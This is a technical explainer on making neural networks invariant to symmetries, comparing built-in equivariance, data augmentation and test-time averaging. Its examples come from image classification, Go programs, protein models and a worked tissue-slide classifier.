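The team measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which higher is better. On 76 test maps, averaging raised the ratio from 37.26 to 37.31 decibels with an ordinary training loss and from 37.54 to 37.66 with the team's own adaptive loss, reducing squared error by roughly 1% and 3%. The networks had already trained on all eight versions of every map, which may explain why averaging helped so little.

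The eight aligned results also give an estimate of uncertainty that requires no further runs of the network. Where the results differ, the output depends on orientation, so Norouzi Kandalan and colleagues use the standard deviation of the results at each pixel as a warning sign. In the one map they examined closely, it was highest in and around sunspots. The standard deviation does not detect errors that are the same in all eight orientations.

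*RiSE* (2026), a method for locating forged regions in images of text, likewise maps its predictions back before averaging. Transformations such as added noise don't need this step because they don't move any pixels.

### What averaging does to the loss

The usual training loss for a classifier is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the true class. It is a convex function of p, meaning that its curve bends upwards. *Jensen's inequality* states that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. For probabilities p_g across the orbit, this gives

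−ln(mean of p_g) ≤ mean of (−ln p_g)

For image A, the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.41, while a single prediction in a randomly chosen orientation has an average loss of 0.48.

Averaging can satisfy the inequality and still give a higher loss than the upright image alone, as it does for images A and B. For image A, the upright loss is 0.11, about a quarter of the loss after averaging. For image B, the loss is 0.22 upright, 0.80 after averaging, and 0.85 on average over the orbit.

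*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* reaches a stronger conclusion by assuming that the data distribution is symmetric, so that every orientation is equally common in use. The mean loss over the orbit then equals the expected loss of a single prediction, so averaging predictions cannot raise the expected loss. This assumption is reasonable for tissue slides but not for photographs, which are nearly always upright.

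The argument also requires a convex loss. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) lists squared error and cross-entropy, the general form of the log loss, as suitable and gives counterexamples for non-convex losses. The argument does not apply to accuracy, which averaging can reduce. Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the true class a probability of 0.55 in seven orientations and 0.05 in the eighth. Seven of the eight single predictions are correct, but the mean probability is 0.49, so the averaged prediction is wrong.

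One can also average the class scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The result is just as invariant, and Jensen's inequality applies again because cross-entropy is convex in the scores too. For image A, this gives a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.66. Averaging scores gives more influence to very confident predictions, which helps only if they are right.

### Correct predictions that averaging spoils

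Most papers report only the net change in accuracy. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) separately counted the predictions that averaging corrected and those it made wrong. Their standard set has 30 versions of each image, combining five crops, two mirror states and three zoom levels of up to 10%. On ImageNet, averaging over this set raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.4% to 71.0%, but a little over a third of the labels it changed were wrong after the change.

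Many of the errors that averaging introduces come from the crops, which give more weight to small or off-centre objects. For a photograph labelled "palace", averaging changed the prediction to "dome". Zooming in can also hide useful cues, such as size, which helps to distinguish a leatherback turtle from a terrapin. On Flowers-102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, roses gained the most from averaging because their petal texture is visible in any crop. Bougainvilleas lost the most, probably because some crops missed their distinctive white stamens.

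The team therefore replaced the plain mean with learned weights. One version has a weight for each transformation, and the other has a weight for each combination of transformation and class. The team trained both by minimising the log loss on labelled images, without changing the network, and used a small validation set to choose between them. They learned the weights on half of each original test set and measured the accuracy figures below on the other half.

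| Data set and network | Single prediction | Plain mean of 30 | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 71.4% | 72.7% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 69.7% | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.4% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| Flowers-102, MobileNetV2 | 90.3% | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 91.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

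On ImageNet, the plain mean provides nearly all of the gain. The learned weights help most with MobileNetV2 on Flowers-102, where the method selected separate weights for each class. These weights can also raise or lower a whole class's scores, so part of that gain may come from correcting the network's overall bias towards some flowers rather than from better use of the transformed images.

Learned weights can save computation because transformations with zero weight can be skipped. In a larger set of 128 transformations, which added changes such as blur, shear and contrast, only 37 had nonzero weights for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and only 20 on Flowers-102. But the larger set did not improve accuracy overall, and on CIFAR-100 both the plain mean and the learned weights lowered accuracy by about a percentage point.

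Unequal weights also break exact invariance over a group, because changing the input's orientation changes which version gets which weight. If the version received gets half the weight and the other seven orientations share the rest equally, image A gets a probability of 0.76 when it arrives upright but 0.51 when it arrives in its worst orientation. Unequal weights don't have this drawback for crop averages, which aren't exactly invariant to shifts even when the weights are equal.

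### Networks that never trained on the transformations

The gains on ImageNet came from networks trained with random crops and flips. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested four networks trained only on unaltered images, using three sets of medical images of only 28 × 28 pixels. Each prediction was the mean over 50 random versions of the image, which combined flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, colour changes and blur. Averaging lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and data set. The table shows the results for the two convolutional networks.

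| Data set | Small network, single | Small network, averaged | ResNet-18, single | ResNet-18, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 88.1% | 59.6% | 87.0% | 55.4% |
| Skin lesions | 75.7% | 73.2% | 74.2% | 75.8% |
| Blood cells | 94.5% | 79.8% | 95.7% | 85.7% |

These losses arose because the networks were systematically worse on transformed images, which averaging could not fully correct. Accuracy fell most with a single transformed version, by up to 43 points, and recovered only partly as the number of versions grew. If random variation had caused the losses, averaging over more versions would have removed them. Majority voting and weighting by confidence did no better than the mean.

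Medeiros attributes the losses mainly to batch normalisation, which rescales features using means and variances stored during training. These no longer fit when the inputs change. Recomputing them on transformed images reduced ResNet-18's loss on blood cells to 1.3 points with ten versions, but increased its loss on colon tissue. Batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the two non-convolutional models, which did not use it, also lost 8 to 9 points on blood cells. Low resolution probably contributes too, since rotating a small image alters a large share of its pixels.

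Including the unaltered image helped when there were few other versions. With one transformed version, it cut the small network's loss on colon tissue from 37.0 points to 8.6, but the benefit faded as more versions were averaged. Changing only colour and sharpness did less harm than flips, rotations and crops. The experiment shows that a transformation can preserve the label and still be a bad choice for averaging if the network handles it badly. None of the networks were trained with augmentation, so the results may not apply to networks that were.

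### Random subsets of a large group

Some groups are too large to average over in full. For example, a list of 20 objects has 20! orderings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) prove how well a random subset can replace the full group.

Draw m members of the group at random and average over these alone. The *relative error* compares two distances from the full average, each a root mean square over all starting versions of the input. It is the distance of the subset average divided by the distance of the single predictions. An error of 1 means the subset is no better than a single prediction, and an error of 0 means it matches the full average. With probability at least 1 − δ,

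relative error ≤ (8/3) √(ln(|G|/δ) / m)

To guarantee an error of at most ε, one therefore needs

m ≥ (64/9) ln(|G|/δ) / ε²

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, ln(8/0.05) is 5.08 for the eight symmetries of the square, and the formula gives about 145 samples. Averaging over all eight takes only eight runs and has no error, so the bound isn't useful here. For 20! orderings, the logarithm is 45.3 and the formula gives about 1,290 samples, a tiny fraction of the group.

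The number is high because a single random subset has to work for every network and every input. For a particular network, the error is usually much smaller. Tahmasebi and Weber measured errors close to 1/√m, so reaching an error of 0.5 took about four samples instead of hundreds. They also prove that the dependence on ln|G| is unavoidable in general, because some groups need at least log₂|G| samples for any guarantee of this kind.

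The bound limits the average error over starting versions, so a few versions can still have a much larger error than the rest. The invariance is therefore only approximate.

All of these experiments use language models, not image networks. The models answered questions about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, and the transformations renumbered the points and reordered the list of lines. When Qwen2.5-7B counted the lines in graphs with 24 points, a vote over 16 answers to the original question was right 81% of the time, compared with 92% for a vote over one answer to each of 16 rewritten questions. Across 98 combinations of model, task and graph size, rewriting gave 24 statistically significant gains and 3 losses.

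The losses illustrate a limit that also applies to images. Averaging removes only the part of an error that changes with the transformation. When asked whether a small graph contained a closed loop, the models were biased towards "yes" however the question was written. On graphs without a loop, individual answers were "yes" 48% of the time for the original version and 62% of the time across all versions, so voting made the wrong answer more frequent.

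In another test, a small transformer trained on one fixed way of writing graphs was 85% accurate on random rewritings and 99.5% accurate after voting over 16 of them. The same transformer trained on random rewritings instead did not improve with voting, because it was already invariant.

### Canonicalisation and frame averaging

*Canonicalisation* replaces the average with a single run of the network on a standard form of the input, which is the same for every member of the orbit. For example, sorting a list of numbers removes the effect of their order, and subtracting the position of the first point from every point removes the effect of a shift. For quarter turns of an image, the program could turn the image until its brightest quadrant is at the top left.

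This rule is unstable when two quadrants are almost equally bright. Suppose the top left quadrant of image A has a brightness of 50.1 and the bottom right one 50.0. The program leaves the image as it is, and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9. If a little noise raises the second value to 50.2, the program turns the image by 180 degrees, and the probability drops to 0.4. The result is still invariant to quarter turns, but a tiny change in brightness has changed the answer. Adaptive polyphase sampling, which keeps the subsampling grid with the largest norm, has the same weakness when the two largest norms are almost equal.

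In *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove that for some groups, any rule for putting inputs into a standard form must change its output abruptly somewhere. One example is the group of rotations in the plane, applied to lists of two or more points. Some continuous networks will then give discontinuous predictions when they are applied to the standard form.

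*Frame averaging* lies between canonicalisation and the full average. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, choose a small set of transformations F(x), called a *frame*, for each input. The frame has to move with the input, so that F(ux) = uF(x). The averaged network is

f̄(x) = mean of f(g⁻¹x) over g in F(x)

If the input becomes ux, each g in the frame becomes ug, and

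f((ug)⁻¹ux) = f(g⁻¹u⁻¹ux) = f(g⁻¹x)

Every term stays the same, so the result is exactly invariant even though the frame contains only part of the group. Canonicalisation is the case where the frame has one member, and the group average is the case where it contains the whole group.

For a cloud of points, Puny and colleagues move the centre to the origin and find the *principal axes*, the perpendicular directions along which the points are most and least spread out. They then rotate the cloud to align these with the coordinate axes. Each axis can point either way, which gives four versions in the plane and eight in space. Averaging the network's predictions over these versions gives exact invariance to all shifts, rotations and reflections. The method fails if the spread is the same in two directions, because the axes are then undefined. When the spreads are nearly equal, a small movement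 of the points can turn the axes a long way, so the output can jump.

Dym and colleagues show that small frames often cannot avoid this either. An input is asymmetric if every transformation in the group except "do nothing" changes it. For a finite group, if one can move gradually between any two asymmetric inputs without meeting a symmetric one, the only frame that always preserves continuity is the whole group. Images larger than 2 × 2 pixels meet this condition for the eight symmetries of the square, so only the full average over eight orientations always preserves continuity. For rotations of two or more points in the plane, no frame of limited size preserves continuity.

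Their solution gives the members of the frame unequal weights that change smoothly with the input. To handle rotations in the plane, one can rotate the cloud so that each point in turn lies on the horizontal axis, and average the results. A point near the centre has no clear direction, so its weight shrinks to zero to prevent a jump in the average. These weights change with the input and preserve exact invariance, unlike the fixed weights of Shanmugam and colleagues.

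Dym and colleagues tested a related method for invariance to order. They turned handwritten digits into lists of 100 points in random order and trained a simple network on them. The weighted frame in the table sorts the points along a randomly chosen direction.

| Method | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 25.5% | – | – | – |
| Canonicalisation: sort from left to right | 85.6% | – | – | – |
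| Average over random orderings | 21.0% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Weighted frame | 74.2% | 85.9% | 87.6% | 88.7% |

The weighted frame needs five runs to match canonicalisation and 25 to beat it by 3 points. Averaging over random orderings hardly helps at any number of runs, because the network learned almost nothing from points in arbitrary order, so even the full average would be inaccurate. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* points out another drawback of weighted frames: each new kind of data usually needs its own frame and proof of continuity.

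## Choosing and combining the three methods

Built-in symmetry and test-time averaging can guarantee invariance, but augmentation cannot. The table compares the three methods for a classifier that should ignore the eight rotations and reflections of a square.

| | Built-in symmetry | Data augmentation | Test-time averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Exact if every layer preserves the symmetry | None on new images | Exact if all eight versions have equal weight |
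| Training cost | 1 to 8 times the computation | Almost nothing per step, but often more steps | None |
| Cost per prediction | 1 to 8 times the computation | None | 8 runs instead of 1 |
| Data needed | Often the least | As little as built-in symmetry in some tests, but with many more passes through the data | No extra data |
| Unusual inputs | Consistent, but possibly wrong every time | Consistency can drop | Consistent, but possibly wrong every time |
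| Remedy if the symmetry is wrong | Redesign and retrain | Retrain | Turn the averaging off |

The factor for built-in symmetry is 8 if a group convolution has as many weights as an ordinary layer, and 1 if it has as many feature maps.

The last row matters most when it is unclear whether a transformation changes the label. A network with exact rotation invariance cannot distinguish a printed 6 from a 9. A network that only averages its predictions over rotated copies may still have learned the difference, which would show in a single run without averaging.

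Averaging predictions over every shift is impractical because a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 circular whole-pixel shifts. The realistic options are redesigned layers and augmentation.

### Symmetry in Go programs

In Go, two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the rules treat all eight orientations of the board alike. A program can rotate or mirror a position without interpolation, and the best move changes in the same way. Developers have tried all three methods in Go programs.

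In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained networks to predict the moves of professional players and built the symmetry into the weights. They forced every filter to look the same after any rotation or reflection, which leaves a 5 × 5 filter with 6 free weights instead of 25. They also tied the weights of the fully connected last layer, so that the predicted move turns with the board. In a network with five layers, tying the weights in this way raised accuracy from 34.95% to 36.77%, more than any of their other design changes.

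They decided against training on all eight versions of each position because it would have lengthened training from four days to almost a month. That estimate assumes that every pass through the data includes all eight copies. A program can instead pick one orientation at random each time it uses a position, which adds almost no computation. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015) did this in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and also tested symmetric filters.

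| Network | Ordinary filters | Symmetric filters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 64 filters | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| 6 layers, 192 filters | 49.6% | 49.4% |

The benefit of symmetric filters disappeared in the larger network. Augmentation may partly explain the difference from Clark and Storkey's earlier result. They compared symmetric filters with no use of symmetry, whereas Maddison and colleagues probably trained all their networks on randomly oriented boards. Maddison and colleagues also had 27.4 million training positions and saw very little overfitting, so there was little for a restriction on the weights to reduce.

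DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, used ordinary filters. Its developers argued that symmetric filters harm larger networks because they stop the inner layers from recognising particular asymmetric patterns. For example, a fully symmetric filter centred on a black stone gives the same response whether a white stone is on its left or its right. The argument is plausible, but a drop of 0.2 points in one network is weak evidence of harm. The objection also doesn't apply to group convolution, which uses asymmetric filters in every orientation.

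AlphaGo instead trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position. During play, it chose moves by *tree search*, which follows many possible continuations and averages the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches. AlphaGo rotated or reflected each position at random before evaluating it, so the search averaged over orientations without extra runs of the network.

AlphaGo's developers also tested explicit averaging in the network that suggests moves. The table shows the averaged network's accuracy at predicting expert moves and its results against AlphaGo's standard network, which had fewer filters and used one orientation.

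| Orientations averaged | Accuracy | Time per evaluation | Games won without search | Games won with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 13.9 ms | 67% | 38% |
| 4 | 56.9% | 27.6 ms | 69% | 14% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

Averaging over all eight orientations made the predictions slightly more accurate but made the program play much worse when it used search, probably because the slower network could evaluate far fewer positions in the time available. When computing time is limited, averaging should be compared with other uses of the same time.

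AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself, kept both the augmentation and the random orientations. It handled the colours by canonicalisation, always encoding the board from the point of view of the player to move. The symmetry between the colours is only approximate, because White receives extra points for moving second.

Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped both uses of the board's symmetry. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) wanted one program for several games, as they explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) are not symmetric, since pawns move only forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters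 chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero won 61% of games in a later match against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps.

These matches show that a program can play extremely well without using the symmetry. They don't show how much using it would help, because AlphaZero also changed how new networks replaced old ones and how the developers set the search parameters. Data were also plentiful, with 5,000 specialised chips generating practice games during 13 days of training. The matches measured playing strength, so they don't show whether AlphaZero chooses equivalent moves on a rotated board.

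KataGo, an open-source program first released in 2019, went back to using the board's symmetry. It trains on randomly oriented boards and evaluates positions in random orientations during search.

Carroll and Beel (2020), in *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games*, built exact symmetry into networks for board games without using symmetric filters. In chess, this takes more than turning the output, because AlphaZero's network has a separate output map for each direction in which a piece can move. Mirroring the board must also swap the map for "north-east" with the map for "north-west". For left-right mirroring, their method works as follows:

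1. Make two copies of the board.
2. Run each layer on the pair. Run it again on the mirrored pair with the copies swapped, and mirror the second result back.
3. Pass both results to the next layer as a new pair.
4. Add the two final results together.

Mirroring the input mirrors the two results and swaps them, so their sum is mirrored too. The same idea works for any finite group and any type of layer. When trained to play checkers, networks built this way overfitted less and played better than ordinary ones across a wide range of sizes. A symmetric version of the U-Net, with four to eight times fewer weights, matched the original at marking regions in images. Having fewer weights doesn't reduce computation by the same factor, because every layer runs once for each symmetry.

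### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

AlphaZero's results suggest that enough data and computation can make built-in symmetry unnecessary. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested this idea on a physics problem in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024). A network predicts where several falling, colliding solid objects will be, given where they were at two earlier moments. Shifting, rotating or mirroring the scene changes the correct answer in the same way, provided that the direction of gravity turns with the scene.

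The study compared an ordinary transformer with a similar equivariant one, which has this symmetry built in. Both models processed each triangle on the objects' surfaces as one unit of data. The training budget was fixed at 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, while the number of different triangles varied from 2 million to 200 billion. With little data, the equivariant transformer did much better than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed this gap when training passed through the data thousands of times. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model still did better.

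In the other experiments, data were practically unlimited and the budget ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The equivariant model had about half the loss at every budget. For a budget of C operations, the best achievable losses fit these formulas:

ordinary loss = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant loss = 0.14 / C^0.236

According to the first formula, the ordinary model needs about 13 times as many operations to halve its loss. The ratio between the two losses, calculated from the formulas, falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest. If both trends continued, the curves would cross near 10²⁷ operations. But the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the ratio might equally well stay constant. The largest language models of 2024 used about 10²⁵ operations, a million times as many as the largest run in this study.

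These are *nominal* operations, which come from a formula for the models' main calculations and don't translate directly into running time. Two models with the same nominal count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time. The equivariant model's software used the graphics processors especially poorly because it split the work into many small operations. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of a 13-fold advantage. Better software could recover some of that advantage, but someone choosing a network today has to use existing software.

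The two models also needed different training plans. With ten times the computation, the ordinary transformer should be about twice as large and train on 5 times as much data, while the equivariant one should be almost 5 times as large and train on twice as much data. Copying an ordinary network's settings can therefore put an equivariant one at a disadvantage.

### Proteins, molecules and images

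The best-known example of a move away from built-in equivariance is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure. AlphaFold 2 had equivariance built in, but AlphaFold 3 dropped it and relies on augmentation. Brehmer and colleagues report that the developers of AlphaFold 3, and those of a model that predicts the shapes of molecules, found no benefit from equivariant designs. Santos-Escriche and colleagues list TransIP, Zatom-1 and TABASCO among the later models that followed AlphaFold 3's example. They say the trend arose because equivariant designs are hard to program and scale up, and because real data are often only approximately symmetric.

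The two sets of results are compatible. Brehmer and colleagues compared two general-purpose designs at equal nominal compute, and neither matched the best specialised models for the task. The AlphaFold 3 team had to build the most accurate complete system they could on real hardware and software. An equivariant layer can be more efficient in theory but perform worse in practice than a simpler layer that runs faster and is easier to enlarge. A decisive test would require tuning each design separately and comparing them after equal running time on the same hardware.

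Benchmarks can also hide the benefit of equivariance. Lawrence and colleagues found that QM9, revised MD17 and OC20, three widely used collections of molecules and materials, contain strongly preferred orientations. As with ModelNet40, a model that scores well on such data may do worse on rotated test examples.

In simulations of moving atoms, even a slight asymmetry can matter, as in the earlier three-particle example. Some developers therefore compromise. Orb-v3, for instance, has no strict built-in symmetry, but its training loss includes a term that encourages equivariance.

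For images, large pretrained models appear to be the best choice when accuracy matters most, although the tissue comparison of November 2026 was uncontrolled. Size alone doesn't make these models invariant, but averaging their outputs over eight orientations can guarantee invariance to those orientations without retraining.

### Combining the methods

A network should train on transformed copies before anyone averages its predictions over them. Suppose that the correct answer is the feature x₁, which stays the same under mirroring. A feature x₂ changes sign under mirroring, but in the training data it nearly always equals x₁. Ordinary training can barely distinguish the two and may settle on

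prediction = 1.8x₁ − 0.8x₂

This is correct whenever x₁ = x₂. Averaging over the image and its mirror image cancels x₂ and leaves 1.8x₁, which is 80% too large. If the network trains on mirrored copies too, x₂ has the wrong sign half the time, so its weight falls to zero and the weight of x₁ falls to 1.

Lawrence and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression with fewer features than examples. When invariant and non-invariant features are strongly correlated, averaging after training can increase the error without limit.

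Another useful combination is to build in part of a group and average over the rest. Suppose a network f is exactly invariant to the four rotations, and let m be a left-right flip. The average of two runs is then invariant to all eight symmetries of the square:

f̄(x) = ½ [f(x) + f(mx)]

Flipping the input swaps the two terms, f(x) and f(mx). Rotating the input by r leaves both terms unchanged. The first stays the same because f(rx) = f(x). For the second, rotating an image and then flipping it gives the same result as flipping it and then rotating it the opposite way, so f(mrx) = f(r⁻¹mx) = f(mx).

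In general, averaging over a group with |G| members takes |G|/|K| runs if the network already has an exact built-in symmetry group with |K| members. The table shows the total computation per prediction relative to one run of an ordinary network, excluding the first and last layers.

| Built-in symmetry | Runs to average | Computation with the same number of weights | Computation with the same number of feature maps |
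|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Left-right flip | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Four rotations | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| All eight | 1 | 8 | 1 |

With the same number of weights, every combination needs the same total computation, because combinations with fewer runs need more computation per run. Building in more symmetry saves computation only if the network can perform the task with fewer weights.

Using two methods for the same transformations can be pointless. If a network is exactly invariant to rotation, rotated copies give the same loss as the originals, so augmenting with them changes nothing. Averaging predictions over the copies also changes nothing, which makes it a convenient test of invariance. If the average differs from the original prediction by more than rounding error, some layer breaks the symmetry.

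It often makes more sense to use different methods for different transformations. For example, a tissue classifier could have rotations built in and learn through augmentation to ignore differences in staining, which don't form a small group.

### A decision procedure

1. **Check the labels.** Ask someone who knows the task whether each transformation preserves the label of every class, including rare ones. Leave out or limit any that do not.
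2. **Check the orientation of future inputs.** If they will all be aligned in the same way as the training data, try a network without any symmetry method first. Invariance may cost accuracy and bring no benefit.
3. **Set the requirements as numbers.** Choose a minimum accuracy, a maximum time per prediction and a minimum consistency. Decide whether the consistency applies to a random transformation or to the worst one.
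4. **Train an ordinary network with augmentation.** Start from a pretrained model if a good one exists. If the result meets all three requirements, stop here.
5. **Average over the whole group if there is time.** This suits small groups of exact transformations, such as flips and quarter turns. Check that accuracy on held-out images doesn't fall.
6. **Otherwise, build in some or all of the group.** Tune the new network's size and training settings separately, and measure its real running time.
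7. **Treat shifts separately.** Choose between blurring, adaptive polyphase sampling and alias-free layers according to how exact the result must be and how much training time is available. Test the choice with shifted crops.
8. **Test the finished system on unusual inputs.** Repeat the test after any further training.

Scarce data are a reason to try step 6 earlier, especially if training time is too short for many passes through augmented copies. Augmentation alone is not enough when the task requires exactness, as in a long physical simulation.

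### Example: a tissue-slide classifier

All figures in this example are illustrative. A laboratory wants to classify 20,000 small square images from each tissue slide in at most 120 seconds. The predicted class must stay the same in all eight orientations for at least 99.5% of the images, and accuracy must be at least 93%.

An ordinary network takes 2 milliseconds per image, or 40 seconds per slide, so the laboratory has time for three runs per image. It trains every candidate on randomly oriented images with varied staining and measures the following results.

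| Option | Time per slide | Same class in all eight orientations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one run | 40 s | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Ordinary network, average of two random orientations | 80 s | 97.5% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary network, average of all eight | 320 s | 100% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary network, average of all eight only for uncertain images | 96 s | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| Four rotations built in, average of two flips | 100 s | 100% | 93.4% |
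| All eight symmetries built in, one run | 60 s | 100% | 93.1% |

Averaging over all eight orientations is the most accurate option but takes too long. The fourth option runs the network once and adds the other seven orientations only when the top probability is below 90%. If this happens for 20% of images, the mean number of runs is 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4, which takes 96 seconds. However, the top class and its probability can change with the image's orientation. The orientation in which the image arrives can therefore affect both whether the program averages and which class it chooses, so the result is not exactly invariant.

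The last two options meet every requirement. Both have as many feature maps as the ordinary network. The table allows 50 seconds per run for the network with four built-in rotations and 60 seconds for the one with all eight symmetries, because nominal computation underestimates their running time. On 5,000 independent test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points, so a difference of 0.3 points is too small to decide between them. The laboratory chooses the eight-symmetry network because it is faster and needs only one run.

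Before using it, the laboratory must check that subsampling preserves the symmetry. With 3 × 3 filters, one pixel of padding and five layers with a stride of 2, images 224 pixels wide would break the symmetry. At 225 pixels, the widths after the five layers are 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, and the sampling grid is symmetric at every step. The laboratory then runs a few hundred images through the network in all eight orientations and checks that the class probabilities agree to within rounding error.

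An option without an exact guarantee needs a statistical test. Even if none of 600 independent images changes class, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.5% at the 95% confidence level. If any image does change class, a larger sample is needed to establish the same limit. Images from the same slide resemble one another, so the sample should come from many slides and, if possible, from several laboratories.

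The choice would change if a large pretrained model were much more accurate than any network the laboratory could train itself. Suppose it reached 96% and also took 2 milliseconds per image. The full average would still take 320 seconds, so the laboratory would need either three times as many processors or a longer time limit. If neither were possible, it would have to decide whether 3 more points of accuracy justify missing the consistency requirement.
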